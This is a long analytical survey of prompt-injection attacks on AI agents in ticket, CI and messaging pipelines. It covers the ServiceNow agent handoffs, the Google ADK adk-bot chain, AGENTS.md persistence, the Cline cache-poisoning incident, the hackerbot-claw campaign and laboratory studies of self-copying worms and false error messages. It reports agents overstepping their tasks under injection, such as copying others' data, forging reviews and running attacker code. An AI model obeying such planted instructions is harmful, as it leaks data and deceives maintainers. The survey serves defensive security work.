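ServiceNow sells help-desk software, and its Now Assist agents can hand work to one another. AppOmni found that the text of a ticket could trigger such a handoff (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One summarises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket and, in its description, instructed the agent to copy another ticket's text into this one before doing its normal work, and to find other agents if it needed help. When the administrator had the summarising agent process the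 ticket, it recruited the second agent, which copied the text. The ordinary user could then read that text in their own ticket.

ServiceNow's access rules didn't prevent this, because its agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and used agents to send data out by email.

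The hand-over depended on three default settings. The default language model supports agent discovery, which lets agents find one another. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically join the same team, and publishing an agent makes it discoverable. A background component then searches the team for the agent best suited to a task. Costello says most administrators don't know this component exists.

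ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour, and Costello gives no success rate, but ServiceNow's answer leaves little reason to doubt the mechanism he describes. He recommends running tools that change records or send mail in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action, and dividing agents into small teams with narrow tasks.

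Supervised mode would largely defeat the purpose of an unattended pipeline. Separating the steps interferes less, and the support-ticket pipeline already does this strictly, since its steps run in a fixed order and the summarising model can't call the step that sends mail. An instruction in a ticket would have to survive in the summary, and then in the draft, before it had any effect outside the pipeline. If the company replaced the fixed steps with a team of agents that could discover each other, an attacker could use a ticket to tell the summariser to find the agent that sends mail.

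### Instructions that outlast a run

Coding agents take standing instructions from files. OpenAI's Codex takes them from AGENTS.md, which is stored with the project's other files. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, explains that Codex loads the file before any work begins, keeps it for the whole session and treats it as trusted. Any program that can write to the file can therefore give Codex instructions in every later session.

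NVIDIA's AI Red Team published a demonstration on 20 April 2026. According to Vaughan, the team built a malicious Go module that wrote an AGENTS.md file during a routine build, and later Codex sessions in the same repository loaded the file's instructions. The attacker already has code running in the build and could do a lot of damage without a model. The file adds persistence, because later sessions load it, and disguise, because the harmful changes come from the developer's own agent.

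In research presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, the security company Novee examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running in their makers' own GitHub repositories. The researchers found that, for Codex, a writable AGENTS.md file could make an attacker's instructions persist, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. Workflows in such repositories may read text from anyone who opens an issue, so an attacker might not need to get any code into the build.

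How long the AGENTS.md file lasts depends on the workflow. GitHub discards its own hosted runners after each job, and the file disappears with them unless the job commits it to the repository or saves it in a cache, which is the kind of storage an attacker poisoned in the case of the coding agent Cline. But the file can also affect a later step in the same job. For example, a job might have Codex search all existing issues for duplicates of a new one and, if that finds nothing useful, call Codex again to search only the open issues. If the first call writes an AGENTS.md file, the second call loads it at the start as though the maintainers had written it.

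The support-ticket pipeline has no AGENTS.md, but the company might well give its drafting model a page of house rules. If a model step can edit that page, perhaps to save a good answer for next time, one customer's ticket could change the replies to all other customers. The CRM line that step 5 writes is less dangerous because it appears only in later runs about the same customer, and the model receives it as part of the record rather than as a rule to follow.

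### A sensor message through two brokers

Unlike the ServiceNow and Codex cases, the public repository *sleeper* involves a message broker. Starlog's *When Your Smart Fridge Hijacks Your AI* describes the repository as a deliberately vulnerable laboratory. It uses MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common in sensors and household devices, with a broker called Mosquitto.

In Starlog's account, a device publishes a temperature reading to Mosquitto, and an attacker adds instructions to the message's free-text description of the sensor. The reading passes through Kafka, and a consumer writes it to a PostgreSQL database. Later, an agent that analyses sensor data reads the record. The agent can query the database and make web requests, so the attacker uses the hidden text to instruct it to look up a table of secrets and send the contents to the attacker's listener.

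Nothing along the way would reject the message, because Kafka moves it without checking its meaning and the database checks only that the description is text. The agent may not read the record until hours or days later, so the listener keeps running and logs the time of each request it receives.

Two of Starlog's claims are weak. It credits Kafka's exactly-once delivery with getting the hostile text through intact, but at-least-once delivery would work just as well for the attacker. It also calls this kind of injection "functionally useless" without a channel for getting data out. This is too strong, since Costello's attacker read the stolen text in a ticket they already owned, and an instruction to corrupt records doesn't require getting data out. Starlog's practical advice is still sound. Restricting the agent's outgoing connections and giving it a database account that can read only certain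 tables would both limit the harm from a successful injection.

The account does not include the model used or the number of attempts, so the demonstration is evidence only of a possible attack path. It also provides little information about brokers, because the attack would work the same way if the sensor wrote directly to the database.

Little other published work tests brokers directly. Researchers have barely examined the risks of redelivery and dead-letter redrives when a model processes the messages.

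A filter on the laboratory's Kafka messages could at least inspect the hostile description. This is not possible on the support-ticket pipeline's queue, which carries only a ticket number.

### A command from a trusted account

The attack in Lisichkin's *I'll Just Call You* (2026) also begins when a model follows a stranger's instruction, but the decisive mistake is in ordinary workflow code. Lisichkin found the mistake in google/adk-python, the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents.

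The repository ran two kinds of agent. A triage agent handled pull requests from the public and could read, label and comment on them. A second agent, based on Gemini CLI, was for maintainers only. It was triggered by a comment beginning with @gemini-cli and took the rest of the comment as its prompt. Before the agent started, a dispatching workflow checked that the commenter had a trusted role in the project, such as member or collaborator.

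The triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, which was an ordinary user account despite its name. The workflow used the account through a personal access token, and the account had collaborator status. If a stranger could get the triage agent to begin a comment with @gemini-cli, the dispatcher would accept it, because the dispatcher checked which account had posted the comment and nothing recorded that the text came from a stranger's pull request.

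The personal token also removed a safeguard, because GitHub's restriction on workflows starting one another doesn't cover comments posted with a user's own token.

Another researcher had already made the live triage agent repeat a marker phrase in a comment, which was public evidence that it would follow injected text. Lisichkin tested the next stage on a copy of the setup in his own laboratory. At first the model did not follow his injected instructions, because its system prompt told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that met the guidelines and presented the comment he wanted as a normal part of triage. The triage agent posted the comment, the dispatcher passed it on, and the maintainers' agent ran his prompt.

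The maintainers had meant this agent to use only a limited set of GitHub operations, but their settings contained no list of permitted tools, so it could run any shell command. Much the same happened in the Gemini CLI case, where the list had an obsolete name. An attacker could use the shell to take the job's GitHub token. With the token, the attacker couldn't change code but could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews.

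Lisichkin worked out how to turn those modest powers into an attack on the project's code. The attacker first earns a reputation with useful contributions, then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code. A collaborator looks it over and asks a maintainer for a review. The attacker now opens another pull request that contains the injection, and the agent uses the token to tamper with the earlier one:

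- It rewrites the collaborator's comment so that it approves the code and asks for an automated review.
- It posts an acknowledgement and then an approving review from GitHub's automation account.
- It cancels the request for human review and replaces the "needs review" label with one that indicates approval.

A maintainer would see what looked like a complete record of human and automated checks, none of which had happened. Merging the code on that basis would repeat the dispatcher's mistake of trusting text because of the account it appeared under. Lisichkin staged this scenario only with his own accounts and project.

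Google accepted the report on 3 June 2026, a day after he sent it. In July it declined to pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code and the programme doesn't pay for attacks that rely on deceiving someone. It credited him and said it had hardened the repository. Human review did stand between the flaw and the project's users, but the forged history is designed to weaken that review. Even with that review in place, a stranger could start an agent reserved for maintainers.

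Pillar calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent being used to attack another in a production system. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a case. A public project had deployed the vulnerable arrangement, but Lisichkin demonstrated the agent-to-agent attack on a copy. About nine months earlier, Costello had also shown that ticket text could be used to recruit a second agent in a commercial product.

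### The same account, a second time

Over the weekend after the first discovery, Google added two more workflows, built on its Antigravity agent toolkit, to the ADK repository. One analysed issues that outsiders opened or edited and posted its comments as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person commented /adk-issue-fix. If an issue got the analysing agent to post this command, the comment would therefore start the fixing agent, by the same route as before.

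The new agent read the issue's title, body and comments, all of which an outsider could write. Its only security control checked shell commands, rejecting certain special characters and allowing only commands that began with git or gh, GitHub's command-line tool. But git can launch other programs, and the control didn't cover the agent's tools for writing files, so the agent could write a script and have git run it.

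The fixing workflow's runner held adk-bot's long-lived token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account. Lisichkin recorded a demonstration in which an issue led to the theft of the token. He couldn't tell from outside whether the token could push code to the main branch or how much access the cloud key gave. He reported the flaw on 5 June without assuming that either had the broadest access.

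By 2 July, Google had removed the affected workflows. It later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. Google judged the impact to be reduced because code had to pass an internal import and review before it reached the codebase. It had not yet decided on a reward when Lisichkin published on 3 August.

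He advises companies to give agents their own narrowly scoped identities instead of user accounts, and never to let one agent start a more privileged one without a control that an injection can't forge. Signing the comments wouldn't be enough, because a valid signature would only show that adk-bot had posted them.

The ADK library had a related flaw. Developers can require confirmation before an agent uses a tool, and the confirmation becomes an event in the session history, the stored record of what the agent has done. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* describes how someone who could insert events into that history could forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorisation. The library didn't check that the agent had the tool, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Forging a confirmation is harder than opening an issue because the attacker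 must be able to write events to the history, which ordinary text in a conversation wouldn't do.

The support-ticket pipeline could easily develop the same problem as adk-bot. Step 5 copies each reply onto the ticket under the company's own account. Suppose another team later builds a refund workflow that starts whenever a staff account writes a comment beginning with "/refund". A customer who can get the drafting model to open its reply with that word could start the workflow as if they were staff. The workflow could ignore comments from the account that posts the model's replies, or it could be triggered by a separate field that only staff can set. Either would work, but the team would first have to know that a model writes some of the comments.

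### Data that becomes code when loaded

Programs serialize objects so that another step can load them later. The loader has to distinguish plain data from instructions to rebuild an object. In late 2025, researchers found that two widely used toolkits could confuse them.

LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, marks its own saved objects with a key named "lc". According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), two of LangChain's saving functions failed to escape dictionaries (collections of named values) that already contained this key, so the dictionaries weren't flagged as ordinary data. If a user's data imitated the structure of a saved object, LangChain rebuilt it as one.

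Yarden Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and it received a CVSS score of 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025). AhnLab's *LangChain Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-68664)* lists the affected versions of the Python package langchain-core as those below 0.3.81 and from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a version of the flaw in the JavaScript edition. With a certain setting on, loading the data could extract secrets from environment variables. An attacker could also create objects from any class that the application had made available to the loader, which might trigger network calls or file operations. This is more limited than running arbitrary code, because the attacker can use only those classes.

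Hive Pro's *LangGrinch* notes that the malicious data can arrive through a model's output as well as through user input, which makes the flaw more relevant to the support-ticket pipeline. A ticket body saved as plain text can't trigger the flaw, whatever characters it contains, because the flaw requires a dictionary. But developers often have a model return structured data, such as a summary with separate fields for topic and urgency. A hostile ticket could contain an instruction to add a field with the right structure. The model wouldn't need any tools to follow it, and the instruction might look like a harmless formatting request. The damage would happen when a later step loaded the saved result.

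LangGraph, a toolkit for agents that work in several steps, had a flaw in the way it saves checkpoints. It normally tried to save data in a compact format called msgpack. This failed if the data contained an illegal Unicode surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code without its other half. LangGraph then fell back on a mode called "json", according to *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. GCVE's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) reports that data saved in that mode could run arbitrary Python code when a program loaded it.

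Outsiders had some influence over the format, because a single malformed character could trigger the fallback, but they still needed to get a suitably structured object into the same checkpoint. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64439* limits the exposure to applications that let untrusted data into their checkpoints and use this serializer, which is the default. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) scores the flaw 7.4, assuming that an attacker needs some existing access and favourable conditions. It identifies the affected software as LangGraph's SQLite checkpoint software, versions 2.1.2 and below, but the package to upgrade is langgraph-checkpoint, which GCVE lists as fixed in version 3.0.

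In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported unsafe deserialization in several AI inference servers, the programs that run models. It named the pattern ShadowMQ. The servers exchanged Python objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and loaded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is loaded. Oligo found that the weakness had spread because projects copied code from one another. A customer who files a ticket can't normally send anything to these internal connections, so the risk comes mainly from attackers who are already on the network or who find a connection open to the internet.

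An attacker can reach a checkpoint flaw like LangGraph's much more easily through a ticket. Suppose the support-ticket pipeline runs on an old version of LangGraph and step 3 saves a hostile object in a checkpoint. The attacker's code runs when a worker loads that checkpoint, which might happen when the job resumes after a crash. The code runs with the worker's credentials, which give access to every customer's record. A guard on the model's tool calls wouldn't detect this, because no tool call takes place.

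## Attacks and exposed configurations observed in use

Most of the demonstrations so far ran on copies of real systems. Real attackers have also left traces, mainly in public GitHub repositories and on public web pages, where outsiders can look for them. Private pipelines are much harder to observe. If a company's ticket pipeline sends a customer's data to a stranger, the company may not notice or may not disclose it. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers succeed against private queues.

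### The altered Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub workflow that used Claude to respond to new issues. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt.

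The job held little worth stealing, because its GitHub token could edit issues but not code, and its only other secret was a key for calling Claude. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how an attacker could get further through the build cache, which stores files such as software libraries so that later jobs don't have to download them again. All workflows on a repository's main branch share one cache, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded its libraries from it.

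The attack Khan described has four stages:

1. An issue title persuades Claude to install a software package, which runs the attacker's code during installation.
2. That code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the older entries.
3. The code saves the attacker's files under the names that the release workflow will look for.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC a timer starts the release workflow, which loads the files and runs the attacker's code with Cline's publishing credentials within reach.

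The second stage is necessary because GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared an overfull cache only once a day. GitHub then began clearing overfull caches immediately, which made the attack possible in a single run.

No outsider could start the release workflow, and no model ran in it. It was exposed only because it trusted shared state that a less protected job could write. The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases, since the extension marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. (npm is the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages.)

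Khan tested only the first stage, on a mirror of the repository and with his own API key. Claude complied every time, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records his statement that he did not test on Cline's own repository, though he had already published Cacheract, a tool that automates the cache stages.

He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

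By then somebody else had probably used the flaw. Khan had noticed failures in Cline's nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February that matched a known side effect of Cacheract. On 10 February an anonymous sender told him that they held working credentials for publishing Cline. He passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all of them. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

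At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only functional change was an instruction to install OpenClaw. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's advisory, describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. It checked its other releases against its source code and build records and found no more unauthorised versions. The editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

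Rizwan doesn't say how many installations there were. The AI Incident Database quotes the security company Socket's estimate of around 90,000 downloads a week. At a steady rate, that would be about 4,300 in eight hours, close to the figure in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. But downloads may outnumber machines, because automated builds may download a package repeatedly.

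That title also states an inference as fact. The stolen token and the altered package are certain, and the failed release runs are good evidence that someone poisoned the cache. However, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says he can't be sure. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title but doesn't show the issue that was used. The injection is the most likely explanation for the theft, although it is less well documented than the rest of the attack.

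Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials and has given up long-lived npm tokens. Its staff must now check that revoked credentials no longer work.

### Attempts in public repositories

Microsoft described two injection attempts that it saw before it found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub action. In one, somebody hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, as Guan did against Copilot. Microsoft doesn't say whether the attempt it saw worked.

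The other attempt, on a fork of a large documentation project, did change a model's behaviour. A bot there handled new issues and could search and read the files and open pull requests. The attacker filed an issue disguised as a request for "diagnostic telemetry", and the bot responded by adding an invisible image tag to a page and proposing the change. If a maintainer or an automated job had merged it, the page would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker, who could have used them to take over the visitors' logins. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to find out which wording worked, much as Lisichkin predicted a determined attacker would.

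In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began a more aggressive campaign. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Sharma (2026), a co-founder of StepSecurity, which sells protection for such workflows, traced the account's activity through workflow logs in *hackerbot-claw*. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, rated the threat as high. GitHub later removed the account, according to InfoQ (2026). The claim that no human was directing it rests largely on what the account said about itself.

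The campaign reached at least seven repositories, and only one of the attacks was aimed at a model.

| Target | Where the attacker put the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | A script in a pull request | The code ran and sent out a token that could change the project |
| Akri | A script in a pull request | The code ran |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | A branch name | The code probably ran, since a step that normally takes milliseconds took over two minutes |
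| A Datadog code scanner | File names | The code probably ran, for a similar reason |
| Trivy, a security scanner | A build component in a pull request | The attacker stole a token and took over the repository |
| RustPython | A branch name | The shell began to run the command, which failed on an encoding error |
| Ambient Code's platform | The project's instruction file for Claude | Claude refused |

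Sharma counts four successes out of seven in some places and five or six in others. His evidence shows three clear successes, two that rest partly on timing and one that was partial. The attack on Trivy did the most damage. The attacker used the stolen token to change the repository directly 19 minutes after the malicious job ran. According to Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, the attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and pushed a suspicious file to an extension marketplace.

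The attacker opened six pull requests on awesome-go over 18 hours. The first four failed and the last two worked. Although no model was involved, this suggests that maintainers can't be relied on to spot a run of failed attempts before one succeeds.

The Ambient Code attack targeted CLAUDE.md, which serves Claude Code much as AGENTS.md serves Codex. The attacker replaced it with instructions to deface the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. A review workflow then loaded the attacker's version as though it were the project's own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers. It did the same when a second pull request contained similar instructions framed as review guidelines.

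The workflow also limited Claude to a few GitHub commands, so Claude couldn't have changed the front page even if it had complied. But Claude could comment on pull requests, and on this evidence only its refusal prevented the false approval. Two refusals are too few to establish how often the model would refuse. Khan, who got Claude Opus 4.5 to comply every time, used a title to request a plausible installation step, whereas this attacker requested obvious vandalism.

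*What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays The Register's October report on research by the security company Radware into a later campaign. Someone had posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each contained a shell command in an HTML comment, which would run only if a workflow pasted the text into shell code. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases but couldn't tell whether the attacker had altered any code, so a count of 83 attempts would greatly exaggerate the known harm. Because the commands were written for a shell, the posts aren't evidence of how a triage model would have responded.

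### Injections on crawled web pages

Google searched for prompt injections on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The study appeared on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as commands for a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results.

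Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions about how to summarise the page. A few were attempts to steal data, and others told an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought these unlikely to succeed and saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Many of the injections seemed to be experiments by individual site owners.

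One page was designed to send AI readers to another page that never finishes loading. A person would close the tab, but an unattended queue worker might keep reading past the visibility timeout. The next worker to receive the message could then get stuck the same way.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't publish the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The scan also finds only injections that use familiar phrases, so it would miss a politely worded request of the kind Noma described.

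The measurement is relevant to pipelines that fetch web pages, such as a timer job that summarises the news, but it provides almost no evidence about the support-ticket pipeline. An attacker who publishes a web page has to wait for an unknown agent to read it, while someone who files a ticket chooses the company and can usually guess what the job does. The ticket's text is also stored in a private database that crawlers can't read. Common Crawl leaves out most social media too, because it skips pages that require a login or block crawlers.

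### Counts of exposed workflows

Two teams have used public workflow files to estimate how many projects are exposed. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) measured how common AI workflows are. In early October 2026, the team copied about 196,000 repositories with at least 300 commits and recent activity, whether or not they used AI. Of these, 6,345 (about 3%) had at some point contained a workflow with a coding agent, and 4,598 still did. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old.

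Among the workflows triggered by an issue or a comment, 85% restricted who could start them, but only 19% explicitly limited the permissions of the job's GitHub token. The *pull_request_target* trigger can give a job the project's secrets even when the proposed code comes from a stranger's fork. Four of hackerbot-claw's seven targets used it. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows with this trigger, of which only 55% restricted who could start them. These figures are based on the workflow files alone. Some of the workflows may never run, and a missing restriction doesn't prove that an attack would work.

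Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, came closer to counting vulnerable workflows. They collected 13,392 workflows that used an AI action, from 10,792 repositories. Their program traced text that an outsider could write, such as an issue title, to see whether it reached a model's prompt and where the model's output went. It then discarded any path that a restriction on users would block.

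The program found such paths in 881 workflows, of which 362 had an effective restriction. It reported the other 519, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them by hand (3.7% of the sample). The researchers did not attack the projects, so "exploitable" here means that an attack should be possible under their assumptions. Project owners accepted or fixed the problem in 24 of the 26 responses.

In 103 of the 496 workflows, outside text reached an agent that had tools. In 419, the model's output went to a later script or command that could change something, and 26 workflows had both problems. Most of the workflows (393) used the *ai-inference* action, which only returns text. An injected instruction can only change that text, so the damage depends on what the next step does with it. In some workflows the result may be no worse than a wrong label on an issue, but in 307 of the 496 the attacker's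 influence reached a shell or an agent's tools.

The total is probably too low for AI workflows as a whole. The program looked for outside text inserted into the prompt, so it would probably not flag a workflow that supplies only an issue number and has the agent fetch the text. Wang and colleagues recommend that design as safer, provided the agent can fetch only through limited commands, but Daelman had extracted a token from a workflow in which Claude fetched the issue itself. The sample also covered only workflows that call a ready-made AI action. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that the share of new agent workflows using such actions from the agents' makers fell from 74% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter of 2026, as more maintainers ran agents in other ways.

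Neither count covers companies' own queue workers, whose code is usually private.

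## Experiments on how far injected instructions travel

Workflow files show where an outsider's text could go, but not how often a model obeys an instruction or passes it on. Researchers can measure that in a laboratory by planting the same text many times and counting what happens. Their results are hard to compare because some studies count exact copies of the instruction and others count the harm it causes.

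### Instructions that copy themselves

Two early studies tested instructions that tell a model to repeat them. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before drafting a message, the assistant searches the user's stored mail for related messages and gives them to the model as background. The attacker sends one email containing a passage that tells the model to drop its normal role, copy the whole passage into its draft and add private details from the other emails. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and may retrieve it later.

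The attack works if the model, given an input containing the hostile passage, produces an output containing both that passage and the private details. The next assistant to read that output then faces the same attack, with no further effort from the attacker.

One experiment used 100 emails from each of 20 employees in the public archive of the energy company Enron. Each employee's assistant drafted an email that became the next employee's incoming mail. The experiment ran 50 of these relays, each 20 hops long, and the hostile email was always included among the messages the model read. A hop counted as a success only if the draft contained an exact copy of the injected passage and at least one private detail. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed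 near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the 20th hop.

The worm succeeded much less often when the assistant had to retrieve it first. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per draft, it found the worm, copied it and added private data in about 20% of replies. Retrieval depended heavily on the email's opening words. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it picked up a hostile email 77% of the time if the email began with a paragraph about Enron, and 20% of the time if it began with a greeting.

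The support-ticket pipeline resembles the relay more than the mailbox, because step 2 loads the customer's whole record without a search. However, its replies go to the customer who wrote the ticket, so a worm would have trouble reaching anyone else.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied how injected instructions spread between agents in a single application. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and other agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the answer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack to make 360 test cases, which they ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted an attack as successful if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the instructions behind it. They tested data theft separately because it needed one agent to read the hostile document, another to fetch the data and a third to write code that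 sent it out.

Self-copying instructions usually spread better than a plain instruction to pass on one command, but the advantage depended on the task. In data theft with longer chains of agents and a shared message history, the plain version did about 8% better. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying the instructions gave each agent an extra step to get wrong.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o was easier to infect than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. This seems to conflict with its statement that GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. Those figures are probably shares of the failed attacks, since they come from an analysis of why attacks failed. If so, attacks on GPT-4o failed mostly because it ignored the instruction, whereas GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but did so incorrectly.

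*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reran the email worm test on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that the worm still worked. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied spread across different agent platforms. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, such as gaining entry, persisting in memory and moving to another system. They chose prominent cases, so this count can't be used to estimate what share of all attacks get that far.

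### False errors and planted evidence

An injected instruction can spread without copying itself if one agent reports it to another as fact. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three toolkits for building teams of agents. In many such teams, an orchestrator model reads each agent's report and decides which agent acts next.

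In the simplest attack, a user asks the team of agents to read a file. The file contains a fake error message stating that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator sends the file to an agent that can run code. The attack counts as a success if the attacker's code runs. That code could, for example, open a connection that gives the attacker control of the machine.

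A malicious web page achieved this in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, and succeeded every time against some combinations of model and orchestrator. Older injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues therefore argue that their attack differs from indirect prompt injection because it targets the status reports that agents use to coordinate. The distinction is narrow, since the orchestrator still acts on an instruction that came from a file. But it helps explain the success rate, because an orchestrator has to respond to errors to be useful.

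One agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator suspected the file was unsafe and read a harmless dummy file instead. It then noticed that this wasn't what the user had asked for, returned to the original file and ran the attacker's code.

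The researchers found that teams whose agents acted in a fixed order were vulnerable too. A fixed order therefore gives little protection if one agent can run whatever code it receives. The ticket pipeline has no such agent, which is a better reason to think it is safe from this attack.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced the rate to 4.2%.

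Planted evidence can also mislead an agent that nobody has asked to read anything. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on agents for IT operations (AIOps). These agents read telemetry (the logs, measurements and alerts that a running system produces) to diagnose faults and sometimes repair them. An outsider can plant false entries by sending requests that the application logs.

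*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the false telemetry steered agents into compromising the clusters of machines they were supposed to maintain. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) gives the example of an agent that replaced an installed package with an older, vulnerable version. The attack was largely automated. According to The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), a program called AIOpsDoom explored and probed the target and wrote the false telemetry without needing prior knowledge of the system. The attack also worked against some defences built into prompts, but the researchers' own telemetry filter blocked it.

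Injected text may pass through several programs before the agent reads it, but programs that only copy a log line don't weaken an instruction in it, as in the *sleeper* laboratory. It makes sense to estimate how far an instruction can travel by counting only the steps that could drop or change it.

### Where in a task the agent meets the instruction

The step at which an agent reads hostile text also matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested agents that call a tool, read the result and then decide what to do next. The agents were given 20 office tasks, each meant to need three tools, with an instruction placed in the result of one tool at a time. An attack counted as successful if the agent then included the attacker's target, such as an email address, in a tool call. The full study had 460 trials and cost less than 36 cents.

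GPT-4o mini gave these results, with 20 trials at each position:

| Tool result containing the instruction | Trials in which the agent reached it | Trials in which it obeyed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys, which for the first result is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60. Most of the drop at the second result occurred because the agent finished the task without calling the second tool. None of these tasks needed more than three tools, so the zeros for the fourth and fifth results are weak evidence about longer tasks.

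The share of agents that obeyed after reaching the instruction also fell, from 67% to 57% and then 29%. Rashidi suggests that an agent that has already read some ordinary results is more committed to its task. This is plausible, but the last two percentages each come from seven trials.

A fixed pipeline loses most of this protection because it can't stop early. The ticket worker reads every ticket at step 1, so it always reaches the instruction.

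Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the injected instruction. In 9 of its 20 trials with the instruction in the first result, it answered without calling a tool, and in the other 11 it read the instruction and didn't follow it. Rashidi warns that the attack's success rate against Haiku would "collapse toward" GPT-4o mini's 60% if Haiku's job required it to use tools. Haiku resisted every time it did use a tool, which is evidence against his prediction, but 11 trials are too few to rule out a success rate of around one in four.

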